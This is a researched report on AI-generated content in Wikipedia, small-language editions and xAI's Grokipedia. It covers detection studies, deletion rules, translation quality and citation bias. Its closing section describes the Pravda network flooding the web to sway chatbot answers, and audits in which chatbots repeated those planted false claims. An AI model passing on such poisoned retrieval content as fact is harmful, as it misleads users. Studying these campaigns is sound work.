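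The volunteer then opens the sources. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* contained an AI-written passage citing works in German and French. Both works existed, but neither was about the beetle, and the French one described a different organism. Someone had to find and understand both works to discover this.

If the citations fail, the volunteer checks how far the problem extends. Tools such as WikiBlame show who added a passage, and that person's other recent contributions may need checking too. The guide recommends talking to the person first, and asking instead of accusing when the evidence is unclear. If a case is too large for one person, volunteers take it to a public noticeboard.

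Any editor can cut a sentence or a section, but only an administrator can delete a whole article, normally after a seven-day discussion. Faster routes now exist, but a high score from an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage, is never enough on its own to use the fastest one.

### Real sources that don't support the text

Wiki Education, whose programmes supply about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, carried out the most informative review of what is wrong with these articles. It ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through a detector called Pangram. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before the release of ChatGPT. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

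Only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had invented sources, which was fewer than expected. More than two-thirds failed verification because a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant-looking source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed in this way.

An editor can quickly expose an invented source, because a search for the title finds nothing. If the source is real and on the right subject, the editor has to get hold of it and read it to check that it supports the claim. The editor can stop on finding a supporting passage, but has to read to the end to be sure that there isn't one. If an article has 40 references, and each takes one minute to confirm as real and ten to read, checking that they all exist takes 40 minutes and reading them takes nearly seven hours.

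Even then, the editor knows only that the source doesn't support the sentence. The sentence may still be true, and keeping it means finding another source. Wiki Education concluded that verifying the facts in such articles would take its staff far longer than researching and writing them from scratch.

The review has no comparison group, because Wiki Education gives no failure rate for the articles that Pangram didn't flag. Students also cite sources carelessly in their own writing, so some of these failures would have happened anyway. But it is very unlikely that they would have got nearly every sentence of an article wrong without AI.

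The findings also concern text from late 2022 to mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad", as Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. Ross was more specific in September, saying that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Neither offered a new measurement, and repeating the 2025 review on recent articles would provide better evidence than either opinion.

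Editors also have to consider whether a machine wrote the source. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the French outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. A Wikipedia sentence that cites such a site can be false even if the source exists and contains the claim.

### How much of it there is

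In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. One was GPTZero, a commercial product whose method is secret. The other, Binoculars, measures how badly one language model predicts the text, then divides that by how badly the same model predicts a second model's guesses about the text. A low ratio means the text is unusually predictable, as machine-written text tends to be.

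Brooks and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of 2,965 articles from before March 2022, which people had almost certainly written themselves. At those thresholds, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.4%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%). Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate from GPTZero's 5.4% gives their estimate of 4.4%.

Both detectors flagged 45 of the new articles. If their flags had been unrelated, both would have flagged about five. They had no flags in common among the old articles, so their mistakes seem largely unrelated, and an article that both flag is very probably machine-written. A flag from one detector is much weaker evidence. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 29 of GPTZero's 156 flags would be mistakes, or nearly one in five, which is a good reason not to delete articles based on a score alone.

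The true share in 2024 was probably higher than 4.4%, since the method doesn't account for machine-written articles that the detectors missed. On the other hand, it assumes that old and new articles differ only in the use of AI, even though the old ones had been through years of editing.

Brooks and colleagues examined the 45 articles by hand and found eight that advertised something, such as a winery or a house for sale, and eight that pushed a political view. One user had changed the result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and an hour later created a new article on an uprising in the same place. Other articles were well organised, had good citations, and seemed to come from people who knew a narrow subject and used an LLM to write it up.

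The newer figures cover different material, so none of them updates this estimate directly. Wiki Education's 178 articles are 5.8% of its total since 2022, but the share rose every term until the spring of 2025. The share has since fallen to just above 10% of what students write, including drafts and exercises, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Unlike most newcomers, these students get an automatic warning when Pangram flags their text. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) used a different method and put the influence of LLMs at about 1% in certain categories of articles.

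Wikipedia probably has less machine-written text than the web as a whole. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They put the share at 11.6% among the few hundred best-connected domains, which include Wikimedia's, but give no separate figure for Wikipedia.

### Making removal as cheap as writing

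In August 2025, editors responded by adopting a new speedy deletion criterion, G15, which lets an administrator delete an unreviewed machine-written article without the usual week of discussion. The argument for the change, as reported in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, is that quickly generated bogus content is a problem unless editors can delete it just as quickly. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* summarises the signs that qualified an article for deletion, all of which took little effort to check.

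| Fault | What the editor has to do | Listed as grounds for speedy deletion in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's remark to its user | Read the article | Yes |
| A source that doesn't exist | Search for it | Yes |
| A real source on an unrelated subject | Open it | Yes |
| A real, relevant source that lacks the claim | Obtain it and read it through | No |

So the fast deletion route missed the fault that Wiki Education found most often. Wikipedia's deletion log should make it possible to count deletions under G15, but the reports on the criterion give no total.

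On 24 November 2025 editors adopted the next rule, a guideline on writing articles rather than deleting them. Its operative sentence, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), was "Large language models should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch." The guideline didn't cover additions to existing articles, and many editors saw it as a placeholder. Over the following months, more and more reports to administrators concerned LLMs, and editors struggled to keep up, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

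On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a much broader rule, under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". The two exceptions let editors use LLMs to translate articles from other language editions, subject to a separate guideline, and to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the LLM adds no content of its own. On 23 March *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quoted the second exception as covering "refinements". Four days later, the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits".

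Adair reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. That is a small turnout for such a broad rule. In The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, a long-standing contributor says a meaningful turnout on English Wikipedia is about 150 editors.

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, also adopted in 2026, probably saves editors the most checking. It lets them undo a person's contributions without reviewing each one if the contributions match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely machine-written. The person must also have been blocked for using AI, have stopped editing, or have agreed to the clean-up, unless a noticeboard discussion approves the removal. If the person wrote nearly all of an article, an editor can propose deleting it. If nobody objects within five days, an administrator checks that the case meets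 the conditions and deletes the article. Anyone may restore the text, but they must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

Removing flagged articles unread shifts the work of checking from people who want the text removed to those who want to include it. It also removes some sound text. In Wiki Education's review, somewhat less than a third of the 178 flagged articles did not fail verification, and these would have been lost if all 178 had been removed unread.

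Wiki Education similarly shifts the work of checking to the person who added the text. Its staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. The text may go back if the participant can do so. In the autumn of 2025, 5% of its 6,357 new editors had text flagged in a live article, compared with the roughly 25% it had expected from the earlier trend. That forecast is the only comparison available, but the gap is large. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia has also warned people when they paste text that contains a chatbot's hidden formatting.

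Editors can also be wrongly accused of using AI. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years says they were wrongly accused of adding AI text and could not get redress. This account gives only the editor's side of a single dispute. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models guards against such cases by requiring more than stylistic signs before anyone is punished.

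### Editors who find the models useful

Many editors use LLMs for work other than drafting. Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to fill in a survey each time they used AI, and 87% of the 102 responses described it as helpful. The students used it to find gaps in articles, locate sources, correct grammar and check drafts against the requirements. None reported using it to write the text, which they had been told not to do. Because the students were judging their own experience, the survey is better evidence that the tools are convenient than that the articles improved.

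The editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said they heavily rewrote LLM output before using it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* links an AI writing tool on Korean Wikipedia to longer articles, though length doesn't show that the additions are accurate.

The evidence on copy-editing is mixed. In an experiment reviewed by The Signpost, LLMs trying to apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy correctly classified edits as biased or neutral only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better at rewriting biased text, removing 79% of the words that human editors had removed, but they also made changes nobody had asked for. The copy-editing exception is meant to prevent such changes, since even slight rewording can leave a sentence unsupported by its source. Members of the public mostly judged the AI versions more neutral and more fluent than the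 human ones. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so current ones may well do better.

Translation has the same weakness. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors found errors in articles by OKA, an organisation whose translators use AI. Editors block any OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification and then offends again, but they decided against a general ban on OKA's work. English Wikipedia has enough people to issue such warnings, unlike many smaller editions.

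Models might eventually reduce the work of checking too. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares citations with the claims they support, though Lebleu told her interviewer that it makes mistakes. Such a tool could still be valuable if people used it only to choose which sources to read first. Wiki Education wants a similar tool for the whole encyclopedia.

If models learn to cite accurately, the main argument for the ban will weaken, because the rule is based on the claim that LLM text "often violates" Wikipedia's content policies. Some supporters have another reason, which more accurate models wouldn't remove. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the ban as protecting a "purely human-written corpus".

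### What readers see before the clean-up

Readers certainly see some of this text, but these studies don't measure how many readers do. The evidence is mostly about how long the text stays online. Wiki Education didn't review its flagged articles until the summer of 2025, when the oldest could have been online for more than two years. Most of the edits it reversed had looked acceptable at first glance, so an ordinary reader would have had little reason to doubt them.

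Checking text as it is being written works much faster. In the second half of 2025, Pangram raised 1,406 alerts about the work of Wiki Education's participants, and only 314 were for live articles. The rest were for drafts and exercises that few readers would open.

Text that editors have spotted can stay up for a week of discussion, or five days under the presumptive route. Readers often get a warning in the meantime. Most of the 45 articles that Brooks and colleagues examined carried a notice, usually about missing sources and sometimes about possible LLM use. But somebody has to suspect an article before adding a notice, and plenty of machine-written text has none. Some of Wiki Education's students set off the detector by copying a section of an existing article into a draft, because an earlier editor had pasted that section from a chatbot.

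People can also read the text in chatbot answers, without visiting Wikipedia. Ross says chatbots pick up new edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles worth manipulating. An editor who later removes a false sentence can't correct the answers chatbots have already given.

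## Machine translation in small-language Wikipedias

English Wikipedia struggles to keep up with machine-written articles, but it has people who can read them. A small edition may have nobody who both speaks the language and has time to check. A bad article may also do more harm there, because Wikipedia makes up a large share of the online text in some languages, and developers collect that text to train language models and translation systems. If training on the output of earlier models seriously damages later ones anywhere, small languages are a likely place for it to happen.

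### Why the Greenlandic edition closed

Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland, has roughly 60,000 speakers. People who did not speak it had filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine-translated text, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 magazine investigation. The text included grammatical errors, meaningless words and factual absurdities. Kenneth Wehr, the administrator who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who did not know the language.

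On 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee, which oversees the opening and closing of language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a forum post, reproduces the committee's reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, and the edition had hardly grown in the last five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-translated text came first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator had to find and delete it.

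Both accounts are judgements by people who looked closely at the edition, but neither includes a count of the machine-translated articles. The committee's reasons also show that bad translation was only part of the problem. The edition had lacked Greenlandic-speaking contributors for twenty years, so hardly any speakers were looking after it while outsiders filled it using translation software. People in Greenland also seemed to view it negatively.

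The committee sent any remaining content to the Wikimedia Incubator, where volunteers build trial editions. Wikipedia's list of editions showed 345 active and 16 closed in March 2026, with 11 moved to the Incubator. Editions can also leave the Incubator. The one in Nawat, a language of El Salvador, became an official Wikipedia in January 2026 after 16 years there, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026). It had been dormant for much of that time, until a group revived it by organising the community and training people in the technical work. Greenlandic would need a similar group, even with better translation software.

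### Bots and non-speakers before language models

Small Wikipedia editions had these problems before ChatGPT. In 2020 a Reddit user showed that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written thousands of articles in the Scots edition, many of them in English with altered spellings. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, grew to 6.1 million articles, about 99% of them written by bots.

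The Wikipedia in Low German, a minority language of northern Germany, followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to a study reviewed in The Signpost (2025), it grew from 27,342 articles in January 2018 to 85,467 in March 2021, while its active users rose only from 52 to 70. Bots had written more than half the articles in most of the minority-language editions the study examined. The reviewer later learned that the publisher has a reputation as predatory, so the study's estimates deserve some caution.

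Bots of this kind usually fill in a template from a database, so their articles are dull but not necessarily ungrammatical. If a fluent speaker wrote the template, every sentence made from it is correct. A poor translation system can get each sentence wrong in a different way, so its errors are much harder to find automatically.

### How much of the web is machine-translated

Some fear a loop in which a weak translation system produces articles, developers collect them as training text, the next system learns the errors, and people use that system to write more articles. Eurac Research calls this a "doom loop" but has not measured it. The evidence for the first step is direct testimony from the Greenlandic Wikipedia and some measurements of the web as a whole.

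The main measurement uses rather old data. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) used web pages collected between December 2017 and February 2020. It grouped each sentence with all the translations that software had matched to it. This gave 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, of which 57.1% belonged to groups covering three or more languages.

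That figure covers only sentences for which the software had found a translation, so it is not the share of the web that is machine-translated. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation. The figure also counts every version separately, so a sentence in eight languages adds eight to the total. Only 37.5% of the groups covered three or more languages.

Thompson and colleagues inferred that machines had made most of these translations, because quality fell as sentences appeared in more languages. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Sentences in the ten languages with the least text appeared in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most text.

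They concluded from this that machine translation makes up a large part of everything online in smaller languages. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation for the smallest 36 of their 90 languages, where they couldn't calculate what share of all sentences had a translation. Their matching software is also more likely to match machine translations than human ones, which may have inflated the result. They don't expect the pattern to hold in languages that translation systems didn't support, so the study is of little use for judging Greenlandic, which had only experimental translators in its Wikipedia's earlier years.

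The study found that the English text translated into many languages was often poor to begin with, which better translation wouldn't fix. Sentences that existed in eight or more languages averaged 60 characters, against 104 for those in two. Linguists classed 40% of the first group as conversation or opinion, compared with 22.5% of the second. When the researchers searched online for a sample of the first group, most came from low-quality articles, such as one offering six tips for new boat owners, that were probably written and translated to earn advertising money. A model that learns a small language from the web may therefore learn it largely from articles like these.

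### From articles to training text

The second step is well documented for Wikipedia in general. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) list several influential multilingual models that were trained on Wikipedia. When they tried to train a DeepSeek model further on Wikipedia text, it predicted the text well almost from the start, which suggests it had already been trained on it.

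The claim that a particular small edition was used to train a language model is usually an inference. Multilingual BERT, a widely used model from 2018, was trained on the 100 largest Wikipedias. Low German ranked 100th that January, and the Greenlandic edition was far smaller, so Greenlandic would not have been included. Later developers have collected text much more widely and may well have included it. Closing an edition doesn't remove its articles from datasets that already contain them.

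The harm the articles could do depends on their share of the training text. Suppose a language has 2 million words online, half of them in Wikipedia, and 60% of the Wikipedia text is bad translation. If everything else is sound, 30% of the total is bad. But developers often repeat Wikipedia several times in training because they consider it high quality. If they use it three times, the training text grows to 4 million words, of which 1.8 million, or 45%, are bad.

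Wikipedia also affects which other pages developers collect. Common Crawl is a large public archive of web pages, and one widely used program for sorting them by language was trained on Wikipedia. If such a program was trained on nonsense, it could classify more nonsense as Greenlandic and perhaps reject real Greenlandic. This possibility is a reason to doubt that language identification can protect the smallest languages. Tatariya and colleagues decided against using language identification as a filter partly because most programs that cover all of Wikipedia's languages were trained on Wikipedia.

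### Do later models learn the errors?

Tatariya and colleagues come closest to measuring the third step. They cleaned every Wikipedia except the English one with three simple filters, which removed characters from alphabets the language doesn't use, identical articles, and articles that closely resembled another. Together, the filters removed 29% of the articles and 12% of the characters.

The near-duplicate filter did most of the work, and it affected some very large editions.

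| Edition | Articles before filtering | Removed as near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 80% |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% |
| Acehnese | 13,000 | 54% |

The filter for identical text removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 articles, many of which contained only the Yorùbá word for "Reference". But 113 editions in languages with very little data ranked in the cleanest of four groups, so small Wikipedias aren't necessarily low in quality.

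For each of 50 languages, the researchers then trained one small model on the raw edition and another on the filtered edition, and tested how well each could identify the topic of a text. In most languages the scores differed by less than 0.05. The Cebuano model improved by 12% with filtering, while the Acehnese model's score fell by 0.12. After filtering, the Cebuano edition still had over a million articles, but the Acehnese edition had only about 6,000, so even repetitive text may have been worth keeping in Acehnese.

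When they adapted an existing multilingual model instead, filtering raised the Acehnese score by 0.08, and scores for most of the other lower-quality editions also rose. A model already trained on many languages seems to depend less on the amount of text in the new one. In a third experiment, they trained one model on 100 editions together. Filtering made little difference, and most languages scored slightly worse on one of the two tests.

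These results show that the discarded text was of little use, but they do not show that mistranslations teach a model bad grammar. Greenlandic uses the Latin alphabet, so a page of Greenlandic-looking nonsense that resembled no other page would pass all three filters. The alphabet filter caught some failed translations, such as an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly a copy of the English one, but only because Assamese uses a different script. Identifying topics is also a weak test of grammar, since a few recognisable words may be enough.

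To test directly whether Greenlandic translation systems have learned Wikipedia's errors, researchers could train two systems, one with and one without the pages that fluent speakers had rejected, and ask speakers to judge the results. Until someone does this, the claim remains an inference. The further claim that these systems produce the next round of bad articles is only an assertion, because nobody has traced a particular error from Wikipedia into a translation system and back into a new article.

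### Why translation can improve anyway

Machine-translated text can help train language models for languages with little text of their own. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, a 2025 paper on Indonesian and Tamil, researchers trained models on machine translations and then, more briefly, on text originally written in the language. These models predicted native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. The Tamil models, which finished on 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of native text, also outperformed models trained only on 5 billion native tokens. The researchers suggest that the final phase corrected patterns the models had learned from the translations.

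The method did much worse than training on native text at recognising toxic language, which depends more on culture. It also needs far more native text than the smallest languages can supply. To match the 2.5 billion Tamil tokens, every Greenlandic speaker would need to have published about 42,000 tokens. The experiments therefore show that machine-translated text isn't bad training material in itself, but they don't show that a little genuine Greenlandic could offset a lot of nonsense.

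Carefully made translations are probably a better remedy. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests models on the same sentences in many languages, finds that they translate best into the languages best represented in their training data. But Maltese does better than its presence on the web would suggest, which the paper attributes to curated translations and the institutional support that comes with being an official EU language. Greenland has less to draw on because, according to Eurac Research, its public authorities often produce legal documents in Danish and translate them inconsistently.

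Despite the poor state of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, a Danish start-up called Media Catch has built an AI tool that translates articles from Danish into Greenlandic for the newspaper Sermitsiaq. The newspaper's editor-in-chief, Masaana Egede, had believed a computer could never learn Greenlandic, according to Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024).

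A Greenlandic newspaper also has staff who can read what the tool produces. Wikimedia's Content Translation tool is meant to provide the same kind of check by giving editors a machine translation to correct, and it can block text that they have hardly changed. But it can't check whether the changes are right, and neither can an editor who doesn't speak the language. Anyone can also bypass the tool by pasting in a translation from elsewhere.

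## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an English-language encyclopedia that the company's language model, Grok, writes and revises. Small Wikipedias can fill with bad machine text because they lack people to check it, whereas Grokipedia has no human editors by design. It opened with 885,279 articles, about 12% as many as English Wikipedia. By August 2026 the total on its home page was more than 6 million, DiResta and Robertson report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026).

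People could not realistically check a work of that size. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), an analysis for the search-data company Ahrefs, found an average of 68 external references per article in a random sample of 100,000 Grokipedia articles that have a Wikipedia counterpart. If that average held for all 6 million articles, there would be about 400 million references. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 34,000 people a full working year.

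### How Grok writes and corrects articles

Many of the articles began as copies. Soon after the launch, Musk said that xAI had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected almost the whole site within three days of its launch and found that 56% of the articles carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. (Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which had no part in the study.)

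Readers can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok accepts or rejects, but they can't edit an article directly. In the early months, half of all decisions came within about three minutes. Grok also proposes changes. In a sample of 34,519 pages, DiResta and Robertson found 225,496 suggestions, 58% of them from xAI's automated accounts. Thirteen people had made nearly 40,000 of the rest.

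In 2026 the system stopped working. A mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the public log began to show accepted corrections as rejected. Of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. After 24 April Grok stopped deciding on suggestions, and 13,002 piled up in the sample, including requests to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

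Grok began checking pages and handling suggestions again in September, according to *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report from CHIP Online. That means readers had no working way to correct an error for about five months. Corrections on Wikipedia can be slow, but they don't all depend on one company's software.

### How much of it is still Wikipedia

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias by splitting the articles into short passages and turning each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how closely the numbers for the two versions matched, with 1 for a perfect match. Articles with the Wikipedia notice averaged 0.90, and the others averaged 0.77.

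These scores don't mean that Grok copied 90% or 77% of the text. Law used a similar method and got an average of 0.79 for articles on the same subject, and 0.62 even for unrelated ones. Two people writing separately about the same power station would also score well above 0.62. Individual passages are better evidence of copying. Both encyclopedias' articles on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India contain the error "Commissioned on 1996", and Grokipedia's article lacks the notice.

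Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia versions in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*. The pairs fell into two distinct groups, with 34% very similar and 66% largely rewritten. The rewritten articles were longer and much harder to read. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok was most likely to rewrite the articles that Wikipedia rates highest, so it often replaced the text that people had checked most thoroughly.

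### More references, and worse ones

Whether Grokipedia cites more than Wikipedia depends on which articles are compared. In Law's random sample, Grokipedia had about 17 external references per 1,000 words and Wikipedia about 11. Among the heavily edited articles, Mohammadi and Yasseri found 20 for Grokipedia and 35 for Wikipedia. The two studies counted references differently, but Grokipedia's rate is similar in both, while Wikipedia's is about three times as high in the heavily edited articles as in the random sample.

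*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; revised October 2026) found much the same in 1,000 heavily revised articles. The number of references grew roughly in line with article length on Grokipedia but varied more on Wikipedia, so a long reference list on Grokipedia is mostly a sign of a long article.

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of about 880 frequently discussed sources, with a rating for each. Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to compare the two sites at Grokipedia's launch.

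| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia's articles have about twice as many citations, which accounts for part of the increase in the last row. Most citations on both sites go to sources that the list doesn't rate. The list also reflects Wikipedia's own standards, but a separate set of ratings that combines several expert assessments of news sites gave a similar result. In those ratings, sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 21% of Grokipedia's.

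Of Grokipedia's more than 40 million citations, only 42 were to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars. Grokipedia also cited 1,050 conversations between users and Grok. One sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt cites a conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described the results as partly speculative.

None of these studies checked whether a sample of Grokipedia's statements was true, so the evidence on accuracy consists of examples. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found two entries about himself, one of which merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist copied Wikipedia's but added that her father had died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017. People tend to check the entries they know most about,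 and they would find some errors in Wikipedia that way too. Adair also found that Grok was good at locating details in obscure parts of the internet, including some details that Wikipedia lacked.

### xAI's case against Wikipedia

Musk has called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and xAI's stated aim was to "purge out the propaganda". Earlier research cited by Mohammadi and Yasseri gives the charge of bias some support, having found a modest left-leaning slant in Wikipedia that weakened over time. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger objects to its source ratings. According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, he blames partisan bias for the editors' acceptance of CNN and The Washington Post and their avoidance of The Federalist and The Epoch Times. If he is right, citing more "unreliable" sources is not always a fault, but it is still hard to see how a chatbot's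 speculation could support a biography.

Mohammadi and Yasseri found that the news sources in articles Grok had rewritten leaned further right on average than Wikipedia's, though in many articles the sources moved left. The outlets Grokipedia cited most still leaned left overall.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the text of 1,614 American politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. A classifier estimated the probability that each sentence was written by a supporter of conservatives and the probability that it was written by a supporter of liberals. An article's lean was the difference between the averages of these two probabilities. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' biographies hardly moved on average. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting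 records in Congress, the lean rose with the politician's conservatism about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily showed no extra shift, but there were only 27 such Republicans.

The classifier can't distinguish between taking a politician's side and describing that politician's views. Grokipedia introduces Ohio governor Mike DeWine's signing of an abortion law with the words "A longstanding pro-life advocate", a description that his supporters and opponents would probably both accept. The classifier put the probability that a conservative had written the sentence near zero for Wikipedia's and near 100% for Grokipedia's.

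In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie used language models to check articles on members of government for bias, and rated more of Grokipedia's articles as biased than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's bias mostly favoured the politicians, especially those on the economic right, but its articles were less favourable to politicians with socially liberal views.

Most of these measures take Wikipedia as the baseline, so a shift to the right could be a correction if Wikipedia leans left. A correction would not explain why Koch and Posztos found the most liberal politicians moving left. The main reply to xAI doesn't depend on where the neutral point is. Mohammadi and Yasseri argue that Wikipedia's public edits and disputes let people see and contest its bias, whereas Grokipedia's bias is hidden inside a model. The unreliable log strengthens that argument.

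Competition may still have helped Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies in which those with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human editing. Editing increased most where the two versions differed most.

### Which AI systems cite it

People can read Grokipedia's claims without visiting the site, because many AI systems fetch web pages while composing an answer, a step called retrieval. The site's own counter suggests that machines do much of the reading, though the counter may be wrong. It shows more than 83 million views for the article on Barack Obama, but DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June 2026. At that rate, the site would take about a year to receive 83 million visits.

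In March 2026 Law counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in Ahrefs' database of AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 24.9 million, or 70 times as many. But Wikipedia also had an estimated 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines, so Grokipedia received about 23 times as many AI citations per search visitor as Wikipedia.

Grokipedia's share of all citations was still very small. Storyboard18, a marketing news site, reports an estimate of 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations in early 2026. It also reports Ahrefs data showing Grokipedia in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Microsoft Copilot answers, 567 AI Overviews and two Perplexity answers. The evidence that Anthropic's Claude cited Grokipedia was anecdotal.

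Stan Ventures, a search-marketing firm, estimates that daily mentions of Grokipedia in Google's AI Overviews fell from 1,000 on 10 January to 132 on 1 April, as the site's ranking in ordinary Google searches also fell sharply. The firm dates the first mentions to early October 2025, before Grokipedia existed, so its estimates are rough at best.

The Guardian asked ChatGPT more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. According to Dataconomy, ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia on subjects where the encyclopedia's errors were well known, such as HIV/AIDS. It cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, including for claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that the newspaper had already shown to be false. The nine citations are consistent with a rate of one or two in every 10,000, because the newspaper's questions weren't a sample of what people usually ask.

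### The Pravda network and two audits

The same problem explains part of a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes more than 10,000 articles a day, by an estimate cited in Daily Declaration (2025). The network aims to influence chatbots' answers more than to persuade human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), which reports on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

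For that March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate a month later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports.

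The citations depended heavily on the type of question. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three on well-known claims that reputable media had debunked | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources have published little. NewsGuard took its questions from the network's own claims, so it was more likely to ask about such subjects than someone with ordinary questions about the war.

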